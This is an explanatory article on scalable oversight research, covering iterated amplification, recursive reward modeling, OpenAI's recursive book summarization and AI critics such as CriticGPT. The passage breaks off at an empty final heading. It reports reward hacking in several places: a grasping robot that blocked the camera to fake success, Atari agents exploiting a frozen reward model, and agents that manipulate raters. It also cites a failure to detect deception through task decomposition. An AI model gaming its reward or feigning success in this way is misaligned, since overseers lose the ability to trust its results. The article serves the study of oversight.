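# From iterated amplification to recursive reward modeling and scalable oversight experiments

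## The two original proposals: iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems reliably on tasks that people find hard or impossible to judge unaided. Two proposals from 2018 shaped much of the later work on it. OpenAI proposed iterated amplification, in which a person working with copies of a model answers harder questions than either could alone. The model then trains on the results, and the process repeats. Later that year, Google's DeepMind proposed recursive reward modeling, in which people use their own judgments to train agents that then help them judge the next agent.

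### Where human feedback stops working

Machine learning needs a signal that separates good output from bad. In Go, the rules supply it. For most other tasks a person has to, either by demonstrating the task or by judging attempts at it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a joint project with DeepMind's safety team in which a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip that came closer to a backflip. From these choices the algorithm built a reward model, which is a model trained on human judgments to score another model's output. The robot then learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by the score. It learned to backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand and got a clumsier backflip.

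The method works only as well as people can judge what they see. A second robot, which was supposed to grasp objects, learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. They could do so because a closer look showed that the hand was empty. Nobody can check a plan for a city's transit system this way, and a reward model trained on mistaken approvals will reward the agent for whatever earns approval.

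Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe such tasks as beyond human scale, meaning that one person can neither perform them nor take in enough information to judge someone else's performance. Developers could in principle wait for real outcomes, but it may take ten years to see whether a transit plan worked. In practice they use a proxy, such as user satisfaction, and an agent that optimizes strongly for the proxy may learn to merely appear to perform well or to manipulate the users who give the ratings.

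### Amplification and distillation

Their alternative is to build the missing training signal from answers to smaller questions. Given a question Q, a person H thinks of a helpful subquestion, passes it to a copy of the current model X, and reads the answer. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H writes an answer A to the original question. H and the copies of X together are called Amplifyᴴ(X). This system is slow but should do better than X alone, so X is then trained by ordinary supervised learning to produce A directly from Q. Training a model to give directly the answers that a slower process produced is called distillation. H then repeats the process with the improved X.

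At first X answers at random, so it can't help H, and X learns only the answers that H can give unaided. H can then use X's answers to these simple questions to answer slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn. X can still learn even if ten copies directed by H do only ten per cent better than one copy. If all goes well, X eventually approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares it with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which used a neural network to guide a search through possible moves, trained the network to predict what the search would choose, and searched again with the better network. The parallel is close, but the rules of Go define winning, whereas iterated amplification has no outside measure of success. Its goal lies entirely in how H picks subquestions and weighs the answers.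 Much of the scheme's appeal for safety comes from this, because X is supposed to learn the person's standards along with the skill, instead of maximizing a target written down beforehand.

A human being could not answer questions at the rate that training consumes them, so Christiano and colleagues added a second model, H′, which imitates H's part in the exchange. Four processes run in parallel:

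1. H answers sample questions with the help of X, and the system records each subquestion and each final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict H's decisions.
3. H′ takes H's place, and Amplifyᴴ′(X) turns out question-and-answer pairs in bulk.
4. X trains on those pairs.

H′ has less to learn than X because it only has to split questions and combine answers. But X keeps changing, which changes the answers that H sees, so H′ needs new records throughout training.

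### A permutation worked by hand

One of the paper's tasks is small enough to follow on paper. A permutation σ sends each element of a set to some element, with no two sharing a destination. Let σ send 1 to 4, 4 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 3, 3 to 8, 8 to 5, and 5 back to 1. Where does 1 land after thirteen applications? The splitting rule halves the power:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

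Thirteen is twice six plus one, so H asks X for σ⁶(1) and gets 8, then asks for σ⁶(8) and gets 7. The last step, σ(7), is a "primitive" question, which H can look up directly, and the answer is 3. The pair "σ¹³(1), 3" becomes part of X's training data.

X can answer the two questions about sixth powers because it learned them in an earlier round, from H's split of σ⁶(1) into σ³(1) = 2 and σ³(2) = 8. X learned cubes before that, from questions H could answer without help. For σ³(1), H makes three look-ups, going from 1 to 4, to 6, to 2. H makes only one split per question and accepts X's answers without checking them, so it never works through the whole tree. The trained X answers σ¹³(1) directly without splitting it, perhaps by a quite different method, because the decomposition served only to generate training data.

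When H relies on X, X's mistakes carry over into H's answers. If X gets sixth powers right 99 times in 100, and its mistakes are independent, H will get the thirteenth power right about 98 times in 100. The paper's training curves show similar losses. Amplifyᴴ′(X) was slightly less accurate at each depth than X was one level shallower, and X was less accurate than the system it was copying. Powers up to 63 need five levels, and the losses over those levels stayed small enough for X to learn the task.

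### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues trained X on five tasks of this sort. A hard-coded algorithm played H and split the questions by fixed rules, so no person took part.

| Task | Question | How the algorithm splits it | Queries to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x land after k applications of σ? | Two questions about half the power | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of this variable? | Look up its definition, then evaluate the two variables in it | 6,000 |
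| Wildcard search | What do the values of a function add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Fill the first open place with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the part of the graph that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labeled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first step of the path, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

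X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, without ever seeing those answers itself. The supervised model used tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the splitting algorithm. Amplification used roughly twice as much computation per question, since producing one training pair took three to ten calls to both X and H′, and X trained on each pair about ten times before discarding it.

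The most important result for oversight is the saving in expert effort, because human time is the scarce resource. It is hard to tell how much of that saving would carry over to realistic tasks. A model can learn the one-line rule for permutations from a few thousand examples, but Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more, and thought that imitating H might then require a high-quality language model.

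They acknowledged other limits. They wrote that the experiments did not show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people would do it. All five tasks have known correct answers, which made the experiments easy to run and score, but the scheme is meant for tasks where nobody has the answers. They also started with a mix of questions that already gave every likely subquestion a reasonable share of the training. In a realistic setting, a designer would have to construct that mix.

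OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a shorter account for general readers, begins with two assumptions about people. The first is that a person given a piece of a task can identify its smaller components, and the second is that a person can do the smallest pieces alone. For example, a person defending a computer network might divide the work into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two could interact, and keep dividing until the remaining work is deciding whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. Both assumptions are plausible for that example, but the toy tasks could not test either one because the researchers had chosen problems that split cleanly.

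### Recursive reward modeling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) builds on the approach of the backflip experiment. It defines an aligned agent as one that behaves in accordance with its user's intentions. In its method, a reward model learns from the user's feedback what to achieve, and an agent learns by reinforcement learning how to achieve it. The user keeps giving feedback while the agent trains, and so can correct the reward model when the agent finds a loophole.

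The plan assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks worth doing, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. The second assumption matters more because it lets someone who cannot do a backflip train a robot that can and, once the method becomes recursive, lets a weaker agent help judge a stronger one.

In step 1 of recursive reward modeling, the user trains agent A₁ by plain reward modeling on a task simple enough to judge unaided. In step k, the previous agent, Aₖ₋₁, helps the user evaluate what Aₖ does, and the user's better-informed judgments train the reward model for Aₖ. Aₖ₋₁ may provide background information, summarize large amounts of data, interpret Aₖ's internal workings, or solve subproblems that the user has split off.

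Leike and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Rewarding it directly is slow and expensive, since someone must read the whole book for every judgment. The user therefore relies on helper agents. One extracts the plot, another checks spelling and grammar, another summarizes how the characters develop, and another assesses the flow of the prose. Each job covers a single aspect of the book and produces far less text than a novel. Most educated people could do it, so people can train the helpers by reward modeling too. Each helper's task always differs from the agent's, and it must be simpler and narrower so that the hierarchy rests on tasks people can evaluate directly.

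An analogy with logic, borrowed from earlier work on AI debate, suggests how far such a hierarchy could reach. In plain reward modeling, the agent proposes a behavior x and the user checks it. This is like solving a formula of the form ∃x φ(x), "there is an x that passes the test φ". When the user can run the test quickly, the problems within reach correspond to the class NP, whose solutions may be very hard to find but are quick to verify. A standard example is finding a round trip through a network that visits each point exactly once. A helper adds a second quantifier, giving ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), "there is an x that passes the test whatever y comes in response". Similarly, a good chess move holds up against every reply. With k levels, the user can aim at problems with k alternating quantifiers, and nearly every statement that mathematicians care about has this form for some finite k. However,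 the analogy assumes that the agents find the right x or y whenever one exists, and that the user's verdict is a clear yes or no.

### One framework, two training signals

Leike and colleagues call their method an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling in place of supervised or imitation learning. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) gives the exact correspondence. If all the agents are versions of one model M at different times, the user who judges A₂ with the help of A₁ is Amplifyᴴ(M₁), and M₂ is the model trained to maximize a reward learned from Amplifyᴴ(M₁). Christiano and colleagues had already suspected that in many important applications X would learn from a reward function based on Amplifyᴴ(X) rather than by copying its answers.

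In the 2018 experiment, H helped to produce an answer and X imitated the result, whereas in recursive reward modeling the user helps to evaluate an outcome, which the agent may reach in any way that scores well. People therefore only have to give feedback, not demonstrations, and the agent can arrive at ideas that no person would have had. Hubinger sees this as both an advantage in capability and a possible danger. Perfect imitation in every round would yield a tree of people consulting one another, and we can at least reason about what those people would do. The corresponding tree for recursive reward modeling has trained agents at every node, and he finds its behavior hard to predict. Leike and colleagues partly concede this, saying that imitating an expert's reasoning step by step aims at more interpretable and trustworthy agents but may be uncompetitive.

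### Weak points in the recursive scheme

Leike and colleagues note that judging an answer is not always easier than producing one. To check a "yes" to a yes-or-no question, for example, a user has to work out the answer from scratch. They argue that judging becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one. That seems right for mathematical proofs but is less obvious for policy arguments, where a false explanation can be easy to follow and hard to fault. The paper does not test their claim experimentally.

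Splitting up the evaluation may also leave something out. If nobody checks whether the novel's ending follows from its beginning, the agent is free to do anything with the ending, including whatever raises the other scores. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the list of aspects to check while another looks for omissions, an early form of the AI critics that OpenAI later built. Even a split that looks complete can omit the question that matters. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped on factual and reading-comprehension questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks brought out what a conversation was about, but splitting the task lost the question of whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously.

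Even when the user's evaluations are sound, the agent is trained on a reward model learned from them, and it may exploit that model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which experimenters froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The score from the reward model kept rising while the real game score collapsed. Continuing feedback helps only if the user recognizes the exploit and marks it as bad. Leike and colleagues consider reward hacking possibly the method's greatest weakness, and they count whether better reward models can overcome it in practice among the biggest open questions.

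All these faults matter more in a hierarchy, because each agent helps to train the next. The argument for trusting the top agent is by induction. The first agent, A₁, is aligned because the user could judge its work directly. If Aₖ₋₁ is aligned, its help is honest and competent, so the user can judge Aₖ soundly and Aₖ comes out aligned as well, and so on up the hierarchy. Cotra's summary sets a similar condition for iterated amplification, that both the amplifying and distilling steps must preserve alignment.

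Real training preserves nothing exactly, so Leike and colleagues make the argument conditional on a bound on the errors. A simple model shows why the bound matters. Let eₖ be the error rate at level k, and suppose that each level multiplies the error it inherits by a factor c and adds a new error d, so that eₖ = c·eₖ₋₁ + d. Take d to be 2 per cent and start from zero. If checking halves inherited mistakes (c = 0.5), the error never exceeds 4 per cent at any level. If mistakes pass through unchanged (c = 1), it reaches 20 per cent at level ten. If inherited mistakes grow by half at each level (c = 1.5), almost everything is wrong by level eight. The induction works only in the first case. Leike and colleagues hoped to keep the errors bounded with ensembles of agents, or with agents trained to find and counteract mistakes, but left open whether this would work. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*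 (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter model of nested oversight, in which every level must succeed. The probabilities therefore multiply, and five levels with a 95 per cent chance of success each have only a 77 per cent chance of all succeeding.

### Five parts of the scheme

Stripped of their differences, the two proposals share five parts, and later experiments can be compared by which of them they contain.

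1. **A person's judgment sets the goal.** No answer key or automatic score decides what counts as good. In the toy experiments of 2018 an algorithm took the person's place.
2. **The person splits the task or its evaluation.** Iterated amplification divides the task, as OpenAI's later experiment on summarizing books would do; recursive reward modeling divides the work of judging. The algorithm did this in 2018 as well.
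3. **The helpers come out of the same training process.** Christiano and colleagues met this condition with copies of X. An assistant that someone trained separately, for other purposes, does not meet it, however useful its help may be.
4. **The process repeats over several levels.** The permutation task had five. A single round of assistance cannot reveal whether errors grow or shrink from one level to the next.
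5. **A new model trains on the resulting signal.** If people reach better verdicts with AI help and nobody trains a model on those verdicts, amplification has taken place without distillation.

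## Summarizing whole books by recursion

The 2018 experiment used an algorithm in place of a person, and its questions divided cleanly into smaller ones. OpenAI next tried the idea with real people on a task that divides less cleanly. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to summarize entire novels. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who were each lead author on one of the two 2018 proposals, managed the team. OpenAI's announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), describes the project as the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques.

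Books suited the purpose because judging a summary properly requires reading the book, which took the project's paid labelers over 12 hours on average. GPT-3 could not process a whole book at once, because its input was limited to 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words (a token is a word or a piece of one).

### The tree

A fixed algorithm cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, where possible at chapter or paragraph breaks, and the model summarizes each passage. These summaries are the leaves of the tree, at height 0. The algorithm then joins 10 to 13 consecutive summaries into one text, which the model summarizes at height 1. This repeats until a single summary remains, usually at height 3. Every task has the same form, so one model can do them all. Wu and colleagues first tried separate models for heights 0 and 1, but a single model worked better.

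A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also receives as many earlier summaries from the same level of the tree as fit in its input. Supplying the preceding text of the book worked less well because so little of it fit.

Each step shortens the text by a factor of 5 to 10, and usually by less near the top. A book of 100,000 words might give this tree:

| Height | Tasks | Input to each task | Length of each summary | Total length of summaries |
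|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | 455 words of the book | 65 words | 14,300 words |
| 1 | 20 | 11 summaries, 715 words | 100 words | 2,000 words |
| 2 | 3 | 6 or 7 summaries, about 670 words | 130 words | 390 words |
| 3 | 1 | 3 summaries, 390 words | 130 words | 130 words |

*OpenAI Summarizing Books*, in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, gives the word counts at each level of a summary tree from OpenAI's demonstration. The 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* became 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then 7 summaries totaling 692 words, and finally one summary of 116 words.

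In the example tree, a person judging the final summary reads 390 words of input instead of 100,000. A reader can also trace a doubtful statement down the tree, level by level, to the passage it came from.

### Training one node at a time

The training loop adds the tree to the reward modeling of the backflip experiment:

1. The best models available fill in the tree below a chosen node, which supplies that node's input.
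2. Labelers write their own summaries of such inputs, and GPT-3 trains to imitate them. This is behavioral cloning, meaning training on human demonstrations.
3. The model writes two summaries of the same input, a labeler picks the better one, and a reward model learns to predict these choices.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the summarizer to score well with the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.
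5. The loop begins again with the improved model.

The team started with the leaves at the beginning of each book, then added the first height-1 task above them, and moved to the full tree only when the model did well on these.

Each node is its own episode in reinforcement learning, so no reward passes between nodes. A leaf summary's reward doesn't depend on whether it helps or misleads the summaries above it. Labelers likewise judge a summary only against its direct input. If a leaf summary says that a character died when she only fainted, a height-1 summary that repeats the death would look accurate to them, and one that says she fainted would look wrong.

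In recursive reward modeling, the helpers' work informs a judgment about the actual outcome, whereas here the lower summaries replace the book. Wu and colleagues found it appealing to have labelers judge each summary against the part of the book it covers, using the lower summaries as an aid and checking the text when something looked contradictory. They thought this might have reduced the accumulation of errors, but GPT-3's short input was an obstacle, and the change would have complicated both the software and the labelers' work.

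### What the feedback cost

For a leaf, a labeler spent about 2.5 minutes reading the passage and 4 minutes writing a summary, or 6.5 minutes in all. Choosing between two summaries took 1.5 minutes, plus a share of the reading time, which was usually split across three comparisons per passage. In practice a comparison took about 1.8 minutes, less than a third of the time needed to read a passage and write a summary.

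Comparisons also improved the model more than further demonstrations did once it had reached a certain level. In a test on leaf tasks with a 6-billion-parameter model, 5,000 demonstrations plus 5,000 comparisons did about as well as 10,000 demonstrations. With twice as many labels, 10,000 of each did clearly better than 20,000 demonstrations.

Without the tree, a labeler would have had to read a whole book and then spend over an hour summarizing it. Wu and colleagues estimate that this would have cost over 50 times as much per data point. The time spent on 100,000 labels would have covered at most 2,000 books. However, writing all 244 summaries in the illustrative tree, at 6.5 minutes each, would take about 26 hours, twice as long as reading the book and summarizing it. The tree saves time because labelers work on a sample of nodes and rely on the model for the rest, which works only if what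 the model learns at some nodes carries over to others.

### How good the summaries were

For the final test, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the other's summary and the models' summaries from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80 per cent of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

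On average, the best model's summaries were far worse than the human ones, but over 5 per cent scored 6, about the human average, and over 15 per cent scored 5. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. Labelers complained most about summaries that confused characters or missed the point of the book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, for example, never mentioned his presidency. Reinforcement learning clearly beat behavioral cloning in the 175-billion-parameter model, and by a smaller margin in the 6-billion-parameter one.

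Using new books mattered because a good summary of a famous book may depend as much on what the model remembers of it as on summarizing it recursively. When the researchers gave the model a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the names changed, its summary still replaced "you-know-who" with Voldemort, although Voldemort had a new name in that text.

### Where the recursion broke down

Scores for whole-book summaries were significantly lower than scores for the tasks at any single level of the tree. This gap is a rough measure of the accumulating errors that Leike and colleagues had worried about in 2018. Each node's summary was scored only against its direct input, but the final summary was scored against the whole book, so the gap includes both mistakes passed upward and information lost by splitting the book. The gap also doesn't show whether errors grow or shrink from one level to the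 next.

Splitting the book causes some of the loss on its own. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A detail in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter, and a slow buildup of resentment may consist of moments too small for any chapter summary to keep. More training on the same tree would not recover such details, because they are lost before the upper levels begin.

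The model's own output was another source of error. During training, the inputs to the upper nodes came from earlier models, but in use they come from the newly trained model, whose summaries differ. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. It gets worse later in the book and especially higher in the tree, and it recurs with each round of training. They did not measure the shift systematically, but found that further training on leaves generally improved the ratings at height 1.

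Human feedback at the upper levels of the tree, where a person depends most on the model's help, brought no visible gain. A model that did its reinforcement learning only on the first subtree, meaning one height-1 task and the 10 to 13 leaves below it, summarized whole books about as well as models trained on the full tree. On BookSum, a public collection of books with reference summaries, it scored slightly higher on word overlap (43.2 against 41.5). In the illustrative tree, the first subtree covers a twentieth of the book. Because the skill carried over to levels the model had never trained on, labeling could cost less.

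More of that feedback may even have done harm, since the last 175-billion-parameter model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before. The researchers had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug or chance. They also found that labelers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. This closely fits the 2018 worry, because poor summaries lower in the tree made the training signal higher up noisier.

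### Set against the five parts

Wu and colleagues describe their method as a specific form of iterated amplification, and also as a form of recursive reward modeling if the lower summaries count as help for the evaluator. Of the five parts, the method had human judgment, helpers from the same training process and several levels, but it lacked human splitting because an algorithm cut the text by length. A person might have asked who a newly mentioned character was and sent that question to a model that had the earlier chapters.

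The fifth part was partly present. The model trained on the labelers' judgments, but only to handle single nodes of the tree, and nobody distilled the whole tree into one model that turns a book directly into a summary. Doing so would have required a far longer input than GPT-3 allowed and would have saved little computation, since most of it happens at the leaves.

The task limits what the experiment shows about oversight. Anyone with 12 hours can read a novel and judge a summary of it, as the labelers did in the final test. Wu and colleagues could check their results only because people can do this. They therefore showed that recursion reduces the time needed for human feedback, but not that it lets people judge work they otherwise couldn't.

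### Now that a whole book fits

Models no longer need a tree of summaries to process a novel. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) gave 150 novels, the longest 488,101 tokens, to nine models that could each take in any of them whole. People still read at the same speed, so the tree could remain useful to a human judge even if the model did better without it. The evidence on whether models do better without it comes mostly from models released in 2024.

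*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) compared recursive merging with single-pass summarization on 194 recent books, using Meta's Llama 3.1. One measure breaks the model's summary and an expert's summary into single facts and scores how well they match. On this measure the larger Llama model scored 42.2 with recursive merging and 35.2 in a single pass. Truncation may explain part of that gap, because the single pass cut off anything beyond 128,000 tokens and the average book had 133,000. The two methods' summaries agreed with the book itself about equally well (57.8 and 57.9 on one measure). In a manual check of one novel, 27 per cent of the claims in the recursive summary were wrong, compared with 20 per cent in the single-pass summary.

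The best results came from giving each merging step key sentences from the book alongside the summaries. The score rose to 45.6, and wrong claims in the manual check fell to 18 per cent. Wu and colleagues had wanted their labelers to have similar access to the source. Evidence from one book is weak, but it supports the same conclusion as the "hand" mistake.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, offer an account of when splitting pays. They write the share of the ideal score that survives as a product:

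ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(aggregation) × ρ(model)

The first factor falls when the parts of a text depend on one another, the second when the merging step combines good partial answers badly, and the third when the partial answers contain mistakes. If each factor is 0.9, the score falls to 73 per cent of its full value. A single pass avoids splitting the text but does worse as the input grows, so beyond some length splitting should work better, provided that the parts do not depend too heavily on one another.

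Their tests used one round of splitting and merging on texts of 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.1's word-overlap score on book summaries rose from 0.19 in a single pass to 0.28 with chunks of 8,000 tokens, but fell to 0.16 with chunks of 1,000. GPT-4o mini gained less, rising from 0.13 to 0.15. Splitting never beat the single pass for either model at naming a masked speaker in a script, a task that depends on exchanges throughout the text. *NexusSum* (2025) reports gains of up to 30 per cent from a hierarchy of model agents, with the strongest results on BookSum, and attributes them partly to avoiding truncation. That advantage shrinks as inputs lengthen.

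Newer models come closer to human coverage when they summarize a book in one pass. Hicke and colleagues matched each sentence of a summary to the chapters it describes. Wikipedia summaries skipped 22 per cent of chapters, compared with 17 per cent for GPT 5.4 and 24 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models gave too much space to endings, and across the nine models this bias was stronger with the full text than with only the title and author. Hicke and colleagues did not test a recursive method, so it is unknown whether one would correct the bias in models this capable. Famous books also make such tests hard to interpret. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly wrote better summaries with the full text than from memory, but for *Ulysses*, *Hamlet* and a few others, the summaries from memory were better in many of the comparisons.

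*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) replaces fixed chunks with splits chosen by the model. It stores a long input outside the model, which then writes code to inspect the input, split it and call a language model on the pieces. Wu and colleagues left the splitting to an algorithm, and Christiano and colleagues had meant a person to do it. On a test that requires labeling and counting nearly every line of a 131,000-token input, GPT-5 scored 44 alone and 56 with this method, even though the whole input fit within its limit. On a harder version that involves comparing pairs of entries, the score rose from 0.1 to 58, and to 76 with three levels of recursion. More levels did not always help, and on questions about computer code the third level lowered the score from 66 to 58. These tasks have answer keys, so no person has to judge the model's work, and the gains are in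 ability.

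## AI critics that help people find errors

Recursive reward modeling needs AI help with judging answers, and the simplest form of that help is a critique, a written comment that points out a flaw. Leike and colleagues assumed that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it. Using critiques relies on a similar assumption, that checking a flaw is easier than finding it. In an example from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a summary places a short story in a medieval kingdom, and a critique points out that the setting is a video game. A hurried reader could miss this, but anyone who has seen the critique can check it by finding the words "Minecraft Steve" in the story.

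Because people can check a critique without help, they can train a critic by ordinary methods and use it as A₁, the first agent in the hierarchy. The logical analogy from 2018 also applies, since an answer x is good if no critique y of it holds up, and the person only has to decide whether a given critique is valid. A critic is also simpler to set up than the team of helpers for the fantasy novel, because nobody has to divide the evaluation into aspects beforehand.

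### Critics trained on human critiques

Saunders and colleagues, a team at OpenAI that included Jan Leike, trained their critic by behavioral cloning. The task was to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, in a paragraph or less. Labelers wrote summaries for more than 2,000 passages and then wrote critiques of the model's summaries. A single model learned both to summarize and to critique, so the critic was as capable as the summarizer. The model also learned to predict whether an answer had any flaw and whether a critique was helpful.

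In the main experiment, labelers listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Each question had three summaries: one by the model, one by a person writing honestly, and one by the same person with a deliberately hidden flaw. One labeler examined each summary alone, and another examined it with the help of critiques from the model. The model wrote eight critiques, the researchers removed duplicates, and the labeler saw the most promising ones first.

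Assisted labelers found about 50 per cent more flaws in roughly the same time. They found fault with 78 per cent of the model's summaries, compared with 54 per cent for unassisted labelers, and gave the summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious.

Labelers edited only 15 per cent of the critiques they adopted from the model, so a longer list of flaws might only show that they accepted its suggestions. The deliberately misleading summaries are a better test, because their writers knew what was wrong with them. Assistance raised the share of planted flaws that labelers found from 27 to 45 per cent, which still left more than half undetected. The writers also judged the labelers' other critiques and considered 71 per cent valid with assistance and 73 per cent without, so the extra critiques were about as reliable as the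 ones people wrote alone.

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so help with comparing answers would have been more directly useful for training. Saunders and colleagues tried this first. They took the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the correct answer and checked whether critiques brought a single person closer to it. Critiques made comparisons faster, and those written by people also made them significantly more accurate. Critiques written by the model produced a gain in accuracy too small to distinguish from noise. The team dropped the approach because it took much more labeling to detect an effect.

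This measure may have understated how much the critic helped. If a critique reveals a flaw that five unaided people all missed, a labeler who acts on it will disagree with them, and the disagreement counts as a mistake.

### Flaws that a model can detect but not explain

A critic helps only with flaws that it puts into words. To see how much it leaves out, Saunders and colleagues had the model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways:

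- The model scores each answer for how likely it is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the answer with the lower score.
- The model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges how serious the critiques are, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious one.

If the scores pick better answers than the critiques do, the model can tell good answers from bad ones in ways that its critiques don't convey. This was the case for summaries, and the difference was about the same in small and large models. On tasks that a program could check, scores did better on a logic puzzle, but critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. The critiques had an advantage on these tasks, however, because the program threw out invalid critiques, so the model could guess at flaws without having to check them.

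Some of the gap on summaries may reflect who wrote the answers rather than flaws the model leaves unexplained. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognize the style of a labeler whose answers often attract criticism and score those answers lower. If the gap is real, though, it limits how much critics can help with training, because a model trained on critique-assisted judgments could learn to produce the flaws that critiques fail to point out.

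The summaries were also fairly easy to judge. Labelers needed about ten minutes at most, so help could make little difference.

### CriticGPT and planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved to harder and more realistic material, computer code that ChatGPT had written. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a model of the GPT-4 family. They trained it with human feedback and reinforcement learning instead of imitation:

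1. Contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. They check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractors rank four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on their own description of the bug.
3. A reward model learns from the rankings, and the critic trains against it as the book summarizer did.

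The planted bugs made critiques easier to rank because the contractor knew at least one bug that a good critique should mention. Contractors agreed less about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on such code did much worse in automated tests.

One of the programs was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checked whether each file's path started with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. A programmer can confirm this in seconds by trying "/safedir2", but might not have thought to look for it.

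Longer critiques catch more bugs, but they also contain more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance with a search that makes the critic quote a piece of the code and comment on it, again and again. In each of four rounds, the search keeps the two best continuations according to the reward model and extends them, producing 28 candidates in all. It then picks the critique with the highest value of

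reward model score + b × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With b = 0.1, the shorter critique ranks higher, at 1.2 to 0.9. With b = 0.3, the longer one does, at 1.9 to 1.6. A higher b therefore favors longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for training, and finding out would require a separate round of data collection and training for each setting.

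Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases where the errors had occurred naturally, and in more than 80 per cent of cases where someone had deliberately inserted them. The people who wrote the human critiques had a median of five years' experience in Python programming and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. They were typical of the contractors who supplied ChatGPT's training data, but McAleese and colleagues think some people could outperform the models.

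Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT did. But their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

The critic also found problems outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6 per cent of the time.

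The 24 per cent counts only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6 per cent comes from "flawless" answers without that filter, so the figures don't show that the critic made people four times as likely to find a serious problem. If the critic had flagged a quarter of all the answers, reviewers would have found serious problems in 6 per cent of the total, the same as in a second reading. The reviewers had also just read an argument against the answer, and some may have relied on it too much.

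McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on critique-assisted ratings is better. They assumed it would be, because contractors who catch more bugs should produce better data, but warned that critics might add consistent biases of their own. Both OpenAI experiments included human judgment, one of the five parts of the 2018 scheme, and Saunders and colleagues came especially close to including another, the use of copies of the model as helpers. Neither team split the evaluation into smaller tasks, used more than one level of assistance, or trained a new model on the assisted verdicts. McAleese and colleagues call critique only the first step of recursive reward modeling and don't know when a second step would be worthwhile.

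### Critiques of critiques

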